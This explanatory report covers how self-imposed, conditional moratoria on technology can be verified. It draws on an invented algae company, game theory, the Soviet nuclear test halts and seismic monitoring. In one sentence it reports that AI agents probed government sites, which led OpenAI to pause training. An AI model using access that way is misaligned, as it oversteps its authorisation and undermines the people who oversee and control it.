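# Verifying Conditional, Self-Imposed Moratoria on Technology Development

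## What a conditional self-imposed moratorium is

A moratorium is a temporary stop to an activity. It is conditional when its start or end depends on a stated fact, and self-imposed when the party chooses to stop without a treaty or law compelling it. A company that promises to shelve a product if it fails a safety test has made a conditional self-imposed moratorium ("conditional moratorium" for short). A government that stops exploding test bombs for as long as its adversary does the same has also made one.

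Pledges of this kind appear in otherwise unrelated fields. Nuclear powers have announced halts to test explosions since 1958. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have said they have stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Sponsors of drug trials agree beforehand to let independent experts see the interim results and recommend stopping. In 1974 biologists held off on certain gene-splicing experiments, and in 2012 they held off on work that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Since 2023, AI companies have promised to halt work on models that become too capable for their safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused development twice within three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In nearly all these cases, the party that made the promise also held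 most of the evidence about its own compliance.

A conditional self-imposed moratorium is a temporary kind of what arms control calls a unilateral initiative. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines unilateral initiatives as measures that one state or a group of states takes to reduce or eliminate weapons arsenals "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". Some are only declarations, while others are physical acts, and not all of them last. They are attractive because they can be made quickly, without negotiation. But they usually come with no agreed means of verification, so other states rely on their own satellites, seismometers and other sensors (known as national technical means). Companies and scientists, as well as states, make conditional moratoria.

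### The four parts of a pledge

An invented case makes the parts easier to see. Marlow is a company that grows a fast-breeding strain of algae for fuel, in open ponds beside a river. Ecologists fear that the strain could escape and choke the river, and Marlow responds with a public pledge:

> If samples from the river below our site contain more than ten living cells of our strain per litre, we will drain our ponds and stop growing the strain outdoors. We will continue laboratory work in closed vessels. We will refill the ponds when an independent laboratory has shown that the strain dies within a day in river water. This pledge lapses after three years, and we may withdraw sooner with sixty days' public notice.

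The river count is the trigger, the event or measurement that starts the halt. Until the count passes ten cells, the moratorium is dormant, and Marlow complies fully even though its ponds are full. Other pledges have no dormant stage because their makers begin the halt on the day they announce it. A dormant pledge is easy to make because nobody has to give up anything yet, which probably explains much of its appeal.

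The scope defines which activities the moratorium halts and which it allows to continue. Marlow's scope has a loophole because it doesn't limit the size of a closed vessel. The company could fill a hangar with steel tanks, call it a laboratory and still comply with the wording of its commitment.

The laboratory result is the release condition, which Marlow must meet before it may resume. Marlow has named a test and someone else to run it, which is more than many real pledges include. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while the company worked to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended). OpenAI gave no figure in the statement for how much evidence would be enough.

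The last element is the exit, which can be an expiry date, a right to withdraw, or both. Either lets the moratorium end even if its release condition has not been met, so Marlow could refill its ponds in three years with a strain as hardy as ever. Leaving out the exit does not make the moratorium more secure, because a party that has not promised to give notice can withdraw without it. Bidgood and Revill list the risk of sudden reversal as a standing drawback of unilateral measures.

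### Near relations

A treaty binds its parties to one another, and a legal ban binds everyone under it to the state. Either can give inspectors a right of entry. Marlow's neighbours have no such right, and they cannot make the company explain itself. A binding commitment can become a self-imposed one while it is running. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, came with inspections and data exchanges. According to *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), after Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, both countries pledged to respect the numerical limits but stopped all verification, and the limits became hard to check from outside.

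An unconditional renunciation has no release condition. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969, and from July 1971 the United States destroyed its stocks and converted the plants that had made them. The Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted site. A party that expects to resume some day cannot prove its halt by destroying its stocks and converting its plants. Marlow will keep its ponds, pumps and seed cultures because it may need them again, so outsiders have to keep watching for as long as the halt lasts.

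A slowdown differs from a moratorium because it doesn't require anything to stop. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had set out a plan for "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm it. To check a slowdown, an observer would have to know how fast the company would otherwise have gone, which nobody can observe. A slowdown can still include a moratorium. OpenAI, for example, described a two-week halt to part of its training in the summer of 2026 as one element of a temporary slowing.

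A self-imposed moratorium is hardest to distinguish from a delay that a company makes for commercial reasons and describes as caution. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, described OpenAI weighing a voluntary safety pause while also turning away new subscribers to its $200 service tier because it was short of computing capacity. OpenAI openly gave capacity as the reason for the sign-up freeze. But a company short of capacity could also postpone a training run and call that prudence, and from outside this would look the same as a real safety pause. States attract the same suspicion. When the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, Ronald Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and had no more to do.

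Asking what would end a delay can help distinguish a conditional moratorium from a commercial delay. A commercial delay ends when the company has the capacity it needs or market conditions change, regardless of progress on safety. If a company can name neither a safety result that would let it resume nor one that would keep it waiting once it has the capacity, it has not made a conditional moratorium in any useful sense.

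### "Until it is safe" and "as long as they refrain"

A moratorium can depend on safety or on what competitors do. People often confuse these two conditions, though they are almost unrelated. Marlow's pledge depends on safety and ends when somebody shows that the strain is harmless. If Marlow had instead promised to keep its ponds empty as long as other algae growers did the same, the pledge could have ended within a week with the strain as dangerous as before, or lasted for years after the danger had gone.

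Most of the famous state moratoria depend on what rivals do. The Soviet Union's 1985 halt to nuclear testing was to last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States "refrains from conducting nuclear explosions". In February 2019, after the United States announced that it would leave the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, Russia said it would deploy no ground-based missiles of that class in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States, which had accused Russia of breaking the treaty, showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022, and Russia formally ended its moratorium in August 2025. Neither pledge required anyone to show that a weapon had become safer.

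Verifying a safety condition requires evidence about the technology, and the pledging party usually has a large say in when that evidence suffices. Verifying a rival condition requires evidence about competitors' conduct, and any of those competitors can end the halt. One pledge can contain both conditions. If Marlow promises to stop until the strain is safe, provided that its competitors stop too, the moratorium ends when laboratory results show the strain is safe or when a competitor stocks a pond, whichever happens first. The AI proposals of September 2026 lean toward the rival condition. Amodei committed Anthropic to one step on its own, admitting outside evaluators, but his limits on the rate of progress need agreement among companies and then among governments. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the Associated Press attributed the dependence on mutual collaboration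 to competition, planned share offerings and a White House unwilling to lose ground to China.

### Verification and its three questions

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its pledge. Patton and Podvig argue that the usual picture, with its inspectors and instruments, overrates technical means, and that analysis and judgement are arguably the most important elements. They quote a working definition that a group of UN governmental experts agreed in 2023. It covers "unilateral undertakings", but only those set out in a verification arrangement. Most self-imposed pledges have no such arrangement, so others can only watch, piece together whatever information exists, and form a view.

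Verifiability is how reliably, how soon and at what cost an observer could tell a breach from compliance. It depends on the circumstances of a pledge as well as its terms, so two parties can make the same promise and differ widely in how verifiable their compliance is. In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow each pledged to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships, with no provision for checking. Patton and Podvig write that American military planning and purchasing are open enough for any independent observer to establish that the US ships carry none. They think Russia probably complied too, but are much less confident because its processes are closed.

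The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, sets numerical targets for its inspectors, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" within a given period. For plutonium, that quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which a bomb can no longer be ruled out. The period depends on how quickly a cheat could work. The IAEA estimates that plutonium metal could be made into finished weapon components in seven to ten days and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months, so a check timed for the uranium would come far too late for the plutonium. The same reasoning applies to Marlow. If algae can fill a pond in ten days and a crew can drain it in one, an annual visit is nearly useless, and even a monthly photograph could miss a whole crop.

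What observers must look at depends on which of three questions they are asking.

It can be hard to establish whether the trigger has been reached. For Marlow, the evidence is a cell count, and the company may be the only one taking samples. For AI, the measurement itself is in doubt. In a primer on AI companies' pledges, the Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model able to coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can run that experiment directly, so testers set easier tasks instead. A model may then look harmless because the testers prompted it badly, or dangerous because it had memorised similar problems.

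To check whether the activity has stopped, an observer looks for signs of inactivity, such as dry ponds, idle machinery or a fall in the electricity bill. The pledging party can volunteer this evidence, which Patton and Podvig call demonstrative verification. This works best where the activity is large, visible from a distance and hard to move. Marlow's hangar of steel tanks meets only the first of these conditions.

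Deciding whether the release condition has been met requires an argument about safety and someone competent to judge it, because a photograph of a dry pond can't show whether the strain would survive in the river. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It conceded that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

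An observer can answer one of the three questions very well and still know nothing about the other two. For example, satellite images could prove that Marlow's ponds are dry without showing the neighbours whether the company should have drained them a year earlier.

### Who needs convincing, and how they can be wrong

Rivals care most about whether the activity has really stopped, because a secret breach would harm them most, but they usually have the least access. Some will not be persuaded by any evidence. Bidgood and Revill cite later interviews with senior Russian academics which suggest that the Soviet military would have disbelieved the American renunciation of biological weapons no matter what Washington did to prove it. Regulators may be able to demand documents, and are better placed to ask about triggers and release conditions. The public cannot read cell counts or training logs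 itself, so it has to rely on others to read them.

The pledging party's own staff are also an audience for the pledge, and unlike most outsiders, they can see for themselves whether the work has stopped. The AI industry's consensus of September 2026 followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of the threat to humanity, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals at a meeting of his own employees. A company that wants to break its pledge secretly has to deceive its staff or secure their silence.

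Any verification method can miss a breach or raise a false alarm against a party that kept its word, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose that Marlow has announced a halt, and that a satellite service raises a flag in 90 per cent of cases where the company is secretly growing its strain outdoors, but also in 5 per cent of cases where it is not, because wild algae are green as well. An observer who initially put the chance of cheating at one in ten should raise it to two in three after a flag (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045)), so one accusation in three would be false. Waiting for a second flag on another day cuts the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, but raises the share of breaches missed from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. These figures assume that errors in the two pictures are independent. They may well not be, since wild algae that trigger a false flag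 one day will still be in the pond a few days later, so a water sample would be more useful than a second picture.

When the evidence is ambiguous, someone has to choose between risking a false alarm and risking a missed danger. Under OpenAI's internal monitoring rule of August 2026, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The company thus accepts some needless halts in order to miss fewer real dangers. That is a sensible default when a false alarm means losing an afternoon of training, but it suits accusations between rivals much less well. If a pledge lasts only as long as others refrain, a false alarm gives the accuser grounds to resume, and the moratorium can end even though everyone was keeping it.

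## Why anyone should believe a pledge to pause

People who distrust self-imposed pledges worry less about false alarms than about cheating. The sceptic's argument has four premises:

1. The party that made the pledge gains by breaking it.
2. Outsiders cannot see a breach in time.
3. The party judges its own condition.
4. Nothing punishes a breach.

Therefore, the sceptic says, the pledge is not credible.

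Premise 1 matters more than the others. If a party has no wish to resume, monitoring is hardly necessary. If it does wish to resume, any one of the other premises is enough to make the pledge fail. Deterring the party requires both that someone can catch it and that someone will punish it. A party that judges its own condition doesn't even need to cheat, because it can declare the condition met and resume openly. So anyone defending a self-imposed pause has to refute either premise 1 or all three of the others.

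The later sections on nuclear testing, bomb material and checking AI companies examine whether outsiders can detect a breach in time. The sections on thresholds, drug trials and research pauses in biology cover who judges whether the condition has been met, and the section on enforcement covers punishment. The AI companies' record on their own pledges is relevant to all four premises. The motive to cheat comes first because without it there would be no breach to detect or punish.

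### When keeping a pledge pays

Suppose that Marlow, the algae company, has drained its ponds under its pledge. One secret outdoor crop would earn it $3 million. If anyone found out, customers would cancel orders worth $5 million. Call the gain from cheating G, the loss on detection L, and the probability of detection p. A cheat can expect to end up with G − pL, while a company that complies gains and loses nothing. Compliance therefore pays when

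p × L > G

For Marlow, p has to exceed 3/5. With a satellite service that catches nine secret crops in ten, the expected loss from cheating is $4.5 million, so Marlow leaves the ponds dry. If the service catches only half, the expected loss falls to $2.5 million and Marlow does better by cheating.

Even certain detection cannot deter cheating when the gain exceeds the penalty. If the secret crop were worth $6 million, Marlow would grow it knowing it would be discovered. Only a larger penalty or a smaller gain from cheating would then make the pledge credible.

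False alarms also weaken the incentive. If observers wrongly accuse an honest company with probability f, and a false accusation costs it as much as a true one, then honesty has an expected cost of fL and the condition becomes (p − f) × L > G. With the 5 per cent false-alarm rate from the earlier satellite example, Marlow still complies (0.85 × 5 = 4.25). If the service flagged honest ponds 40 per cent of the time, the left side would drop to 2.5, and Marlow would no longer have enough incentive to comply.

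None of this accounts for timing, and a breach discovered too late to punish may as well have stayed secret. The relevant measure is breakout time, the time a party that resumes would need to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose Marlow needs six months of secret growing to win a ten-year fuel contract, after which no boycott could hurt it. Inspectors visit once a month, and each visit has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing the crop. Over a year, they would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing it. But if customers need three months to organise a boycott, only the first three visits count, and these have a 66 per cent chance of catching the company, which is just enough to deter it. If Marlow could win the contract in four months, only one visit would count, and cheating would be profitable even with the same inspections and penalty.

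For a pledge to be credible, the time to detect a breach plus the time to respond must be shorter than the breakout time. A pledge can become less credible even if its wording stays the same, because improvements in the technology can shorten the breakout time.

### Two games with the same moves

In Marlow's case, G, the gain from resuming, was a fixed sum. Between rivals, G depends on what the other side does and on whether the party that resumes wants to win the race or would prefer that nobody ran it. Game theory has a standard model for each of these two preferences. In both, two rivals separately choose whether to pause or continue, and each player's score is higher for outcomes it prefers.

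| You | Your rival | Your score in a prisoner's dilemma | Your score in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pauses | 3 | 4 |
| Continue | Pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Continue | Continues | 2 | 2 |
| Pause | Continues | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player prefers racing ahead alone to a joint pause. Continuing then scores one point more than pausing whatever the rival does, so perfect proof that the rival has stopped doesn't help, because the player then knows it can race ahead alone.

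In an assurance game, each side prefers to pause if the other does, perhaps because it thinks the technology is too dangerous to be worth winning. The only reason to continue is fear of pausing alone. If a player believes that its rival will pause with probability q, then pausing has an expected score of 1 + 3q and continuing has 2 + q, so the player should pause whenever q is above one half. Verification raises q, which in this game is enough to make pausing the better choice. The worse it would be to pause alone, the more certain a player needs to be. If pausing alone scored −5 instead of 1, q would have to exceed seven-eighths.

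Cooperation is easier to sustain when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated. If the two sides choose again every year, a cheat gains a point in the first year but loses a point in every later year, once its rival has found out and resumed development. Verification matters here too, because it makes this retaliation possible. But the threat of later losses won't deter a party that can break out in its first year of cheating.

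Premise 1 therefore holds for a party in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but not for a party that is in an assurance game and expects its rival to pause. But nobody can see a rival's preferences, and a rival that plans to race ahead would also claim to prefer a joint pause.

### Cheap words and costly signals

Game theorists call a claim like that cheap talk. Making it requires no sacrifice, so insincere parties can make it as easily as sincere ones. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling worked on the same problem in reverse: how the United States could convince others that it would go to war for distant allies. His answer was that a state could tie its own hands so that it could no longer easily back out (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

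Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty, such as the anger of voters at home, that they suffer only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs by spending money up front, for instance on mobilising troops, that they can't recover whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Fearon conceded that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

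Marlow would tie its hands by signing a contract to refund its customers if it refilled the ponds early, and it would sink a cost by scrapping its pumps. The halt itself fits neither description well, because the company pays for it each month in lost sales. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls these instalment costs and points out that when a party can stop paying them, the signal needs tied hands to back it up. A moratorium has this weakness, since six months of restraint are good evidence that a party held back during that time but rather weaker evidence that it will do so in the seventh month.

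Quek also tested how much a signal has to cost before people believe it. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Different groups were told that the threat had cost 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and then rated how likely the country was to carry it out. When the cost was sunk, due only if the country failed to follow through, or due in instalments, only a cost of 10 raised their ratings. A cost of 2 also raised them when the country paid it at once but would recover it by keeping its word. Marlow could send that kind of signal by buying closed tanks that pay for themselves only if the ponds stay empty. The results suggest that token gestures usually do little to win trust, but these were online volunteers judging an imaginary threat, and defence ministries judging a real promise of restraint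 may think differently.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed starting with small gestures, in a scheme he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. As Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* summarises it, one side announces a small conciliatory move, then makes it without waiting for agreement. If the other side responds in kind, the moves get bigger. This suits an assurance game, because both sides can learn about each other while little is at stake. In a prisoner's dilemma, GRIT reveals an exploitative rival at little risk but does nothing to change the rival's mind. If Quek's respondents are any guide, a step small enough to be safe may also be too small to persuade anyone.

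### The Soviet halt of 1985

Less than five months after taking office, Mikhail Gorbachev announced, without taking smaller steps first, that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima.

The United States kept testing, so the pledge's terms left the Soviet Union free to resume at the start of 1986. Gorbachev instead extended the halt by three months as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. In March he promised that the Soviet Union would not test after the end of that month until the United States did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban*. The United States tested in Nevada within days, but the halt continued. Gorbachev extended it in May, in a speech about the Chernobyl accident, and again in August. The halt ended in February 1987 after about 19 months, during which the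 United States carried out more than 20 tests.

Using archival records, Bidgood and Revill identify several reasons American officials dismissed the offer. Many remembered the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which the Soviet Union had ended abruptly. Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow, recalled that American officials were determined "never to be taken in again". The timing also looked suspicious. The United States was in the middle of a nuclear build-up that had begun in 1981, while Soviet modernisation had slowed, and some policymakers believed the Soviets had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before stopping. Others thought Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for defending against missiles from space. Soviet papers prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit suggest this was at least part of his calculation.

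The way Gorbachev delivered the message didn't help. He wrote to Reagan privately on 28 July and told the world the next day, which Matlock regarded as the usual Soviet procedure when no agreement was expected. The White House behaved similarly, hurrying out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada so that it could announce its own offer first. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

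If the Soviets had nothing left to test, as was charged, they had little to gain by cheating, so the charge is an odd reason to distrust them. White House spokesman Larry Speakes came close to admitting this in January 1986 when he said that the Soviet Union "now does not need to test", according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. A pause that gives up little is easy to believe, but it is a poor sign of goodwill because it reveals almost nothing about intentions. A pause that gives up more reveals more, but it also gives the party that pledged it a stronger reason to break it.

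Verification was not the main obstacle, although officials often talked as if it were. On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt, even though, as Time noted, his government had kept foreigners away from its most sensitive military sites throughout 25 years of arms control talks. A White House statement of 19 December (Reagan Library, 1985) called verification an issue "quite separate from that of a moratorium". Four days later Reagan approved *National Security Decision Directive Number 203* (White House, 1985), which said the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security.

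That position fits neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game, because in both games each side would rather both paused than both continued. Reagan's directive ranked both sides testing above both sides stopping, which game theorists call deadlock, and proof that the Soviets had stopped could not have changed that preference. He had sounded more flexible in August, when he told reporters that a halt "would be fine" once the United States had completed its own tests, according to The Press' *Reagan not ready yet* (1985). But the directive is probably the better guide to policy, because it was an internal paper written for officials who had to act on it.

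### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

A group of American scientists set out to show that a test ban could be monitored from inside the Soviet Union. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan. Private foundations paid most of the American share of the cost. A team from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*).

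They first used portable instruments to measure background noise and choose the sites. By early November they had finished building the permanent stations, on granite hills at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. Each had a borehole 70 to 100 metres deep to shield a seismometer from surface noise. Soviet staff were to live at the stations all year, with American visitors based at Karkaralinsk. The plan also included three matching stations around the American test site in Nevada.

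The scientists wanted to learn how the local rock carries seismic waves, because that determines how small an explosion a station can detect and how accurately anyone can estimate its size. According to a project summary on the research-grant database Grantome, Western researchers had previously relied on Soviet publications and on recordings from outside the region. The nearest outside stations were in Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the waves had to cross geologically active zones to reach them.

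The first instruments arrived eleven months into the moratorium, and three stations around one test site could not rule out an explosion thousands of kilometres away. The stations probably mattered more as a signal than as a check on the moratorium. The Soviet government had let foreign scientists work beside one of its most secret places, and it could not take back what they had learned there. In Fearon's terms, this access was closer to a sunk cost than anything in Gorbachev's speeches. It still did not change the Reagan administration's position. In August 1986, after the latest Soviet extension, a State Department spokesman repeated that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", the Los Angeles Times reported.

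### Why the halt ended

By then the pause was becoming harder to defend at home. In August 1986, analysts at the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored Soviet broadcasts, observed that Gorbachev had made unusual efforts to justify the extension to the Soviet public and might be under pressure to resume testing (FBIS 1986).

A secret memorandum from that December shows the Soviet motives much more clearly. Five senior officials, including the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, and the former ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent it to the Central Committee, and it is now available from the Wilson Center as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). They wrote that the halt had been of "great importance in political terms", but they counted 23 American tests since it began and warned that continuing it might harm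 Soviet security. They proposed to resume testing only after the first American explosion of 1987 and to keep the number of tests near its earlier level to avoid losing the goodwill the halt had earned. They also chose the day of the announcement to suit the Western press, which ran its fullest analysis at the end of the week.

This is the best available evidence on premise 1, and it supports the sceptic only in part. When Gorbachev announced the halt, the Soviet Union had little to gain by testing and could win a good deal of favourable publicity by abstaining. Each American explosion increased the disadvantage of abstaining. When the officials judged that disadvantage too great, they recommended ending the halt publicly. They also wrote of a "need for us to resume tests" in a secret paper, where they had no reason to pretend that testing had stopped. So the halt was almost certainly real.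 It also lasted more than a year after its own condition had failed, and the Soviet leadership gave notice before ending it, which weakens the sceptic's objection that a pledge kept only while it suits its maker isn't worth much.

On 18 December 1986, the Soviet government published its decision to end its freeze on nuclear tests. It complained of "serious sacrifices" but offered to stop testing again "on any day of any month" if the United States did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Will End Freeze on Nuclear Arms Tests* (1986). A White House spokesman replied that whether the Soviets resumed was "their business". The United States tested in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing later that month.

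### What the halt achieved

The moratorium produced no joint halt and, while it lasted, no new legal limit on testing. Its later effects are disputed. American and Soviet experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations. In 1988 they visited each other's test sites and carried out a joint experiment in measuring explosions, and in 1990 two testing treaties from the 1970s came into force. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped by putting testing limits back on the agenda. They cite Alan Collins, who studied the episode as a case of GRIT and argued that Soviet persistence began to wear down Western suspicion. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman found that the halt improved the Soviet image among the American public and US allies, but among only "a few Reagan administration officials".

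The same events have a rival explanation. Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites in September 1984, almost a year before the moratorium, and the two governments eventually followed his approach of verifying the old treaties first and then talking about new limits. Tong Zhao, who contributed a commentary to Bidgood and Revill's study, credits the American counteroffer with opening the way. Both accounts could be partly right. Relations were also improving for reasons that had little to do with testing, so it is hard to say how much would have happened without the halt.

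A later pause may have had the clearest influence. Gorbachev announced another one-year test moratorium in October 1991, and Boris Yeltsin extended it. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, the moratorium prompted members of both parties in Congress to introduce the bill that halted American testing in October 1992.

### When rivals follow

That second Soviet moratorium was part of an exchange that went far better than the first moratorium had. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, which he intended to make regardless of what the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev answered eight days later with a long list of his own. Bidgood and Revill compared this exchange with the 1985 halt and with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons to try to work out when a rival is likely to reciprocate.

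Bidgood and Revill found that it helps if both sides are at a similar stage of weapons development, preferably one where they have finished building. In 1985 only the Soviet Union was near that point, but by 1991 the United States was too. Domestic pressure can also help. Bush faced a budget deficit of about $200 billion, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save some 11 billion roubles. How the offer is delivered seems to matter too. Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to choose measures that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and to show publicly that they have carried them out even if nobody responds. They also conclude that the other side will read the signal correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists, which suggests that a unilateral pause is unlikely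 to create trust from nothing.

Three cases can give only limited support to these findings, which Bidgood and Revill present as hypotheses. All three involve the same two superpowers and weapons of mass destruction. Between 1985 and 1991 almost everything changed in a favourable direction at once, including relations between the two countries, the state of their arsenals, Soviet finances and the manner of the announcement, so comparing the two episodes cannot show which change made the difference. The biological weapons case also fits some of the advice badly, because Nixon seems to have given the Soviet Union no private warning, yet a treaty followed within two and a half years.

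Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and Russia and China responded coldly, much as the finding about trust would predict. India and Pakistan are harder to reconcile with that finding. Each declared its own moratorium on nuclear testing after 1998, and as Rabia Akhtar points out in another commentary published with the study, both moratoria have held through repeated crises, with no binding agreement and very little trust. Perhaps trust matters more for persuading a rival to stop than for maintaining a pause once each side can see that the other has stopped.

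## Detecting a breach in nuclear test moratoria

It is easier to tell whether a rival has stopped testing nuclear weapons than whether it has stopped most other activities, because a large enough explosion shakes the ground on other continents. Nuclear testing is therefore a favourable case for anyone who doubts the sceptic's second premise, that outsiders cannot see a breach in time. If outsiders can't detect a nuclear test in time, they are unlikely to detect a breach in a laboratory or a data centre.

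### How a tremor becomes evidence

In an ordinary underground test, a crew places the device deep in a hole, in close contact with the rock. The explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. P waves, which arrive first, squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. The slower S waves shake it from side to side.

The ground is always moving slightly, so analysts first have to separate the seismic waves of a possible test from background noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the international monitoring network does this. A computer divides the average ground motion over a short window by the average over a longer one, and logs an arrival when the ratio passes a set value. Lowering that value catches fainter signals but also logs more noise. If a station combines recordings from 16 instruments spread over a few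 kilometres, the noise partly cancels. The station can then in principle detect signals a quarter as strong as a single instrument could, because the gain is the square root of the number of instruments.

Analysts can conclude little from a single arrival, so the computer next searches for one place and time that would explain arrivals at several stations, and analysts review the results. The gap between the arrival times of P and S waves gives a rough distance to the source. P waves travel at about 8 kilometres a second through the rock beneath the crust and S waves at about 4.5, so the gap grows by roughly a second for every 10 kilometres. A station that records a gap of 70 seconds is about 720 kilometres from the source, and distances from three stations are enough to fix a point on the map.

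Once an event has been located, analysts have to work out whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every station should be a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the first movement is a push at some stations and a pull at others. Sliding also makes strong S waves, while an explosion puts more of its energy into P waves. Depth can rule out an explosion, since many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can dig. All these signs are harder to read in smaller events, because fewer stations record those events clearly.

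Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound sensors can detect an explosion but cannot show that it was nuclear. For that, monitors need radioactive material, and the most useful is xenon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing and can seep up through cracks that trap other debris. Fission produces several radioactive forms of it. Reactors and factories making medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts compare the proportions of the different forms and use weather records to trace the air back to its source. A station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up xenon about two weeks after North Korea's first test, in October 2006, but no station found any after the second, in 2009. The forms that monitors look for have half-lives of nine hours to twelve days, so if a test site holds its gas for a few months, too little may remain to detect.

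### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The American officials who dismissed Gorbachev's 1985 testing halt remembered an earlier moratorium as a trick. When that earlier moratorium was being debated, most of the argument was about seismology.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to design a system for policing a test ban. They proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships. They thought this network would have a good chance of identifying underground explosions down to about five kilotons, equivalent to 5,000 tonnes of TNT or a third of the Hiroshima bomb. But they expected that 20 to 100 events a year of at least that strength would be indistinguishable from earthquakes on the instruments, so inspectors would have to visit the sites.

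The day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty negotiations were due to begin, if the Soviet Union also stopped. Britain made the same offer. The Soviet Union fired two more shots in the first days of November and then stopped. Eisenhower said these tests had released the United States from its promise, but that he would keep it for the time being.

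The experts had based their confidence on data from only one fully contained underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American shot called Rainier. In October 1958, just before the halt, the United States conducted several more underground tests, which produced weaker signals than Rainier had led people to expect. This meant that many more small earthquakes could be mistaken for a bomb of a given yield. The push-or-pull test also turned out to be harder to apply than the experts had assumed. The Americans now estimated that the smallest explosion the proposed network could identify was about 20 kilotons, up from five. Soviet scientists, who heard this in January 1959, suspected that the Americans had set out to find unfavorable results.

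Early in 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, argued that a country could muffle a secret underground test by exploding the bomb in the middle of a huge cavity, a technique called decoupling. A bomb exploded in close contact with rock crushes and shoves the rock around it. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is so low that the rock flexes and springs back, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that decoupling could shrink the seismic signal 300-fold, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion.

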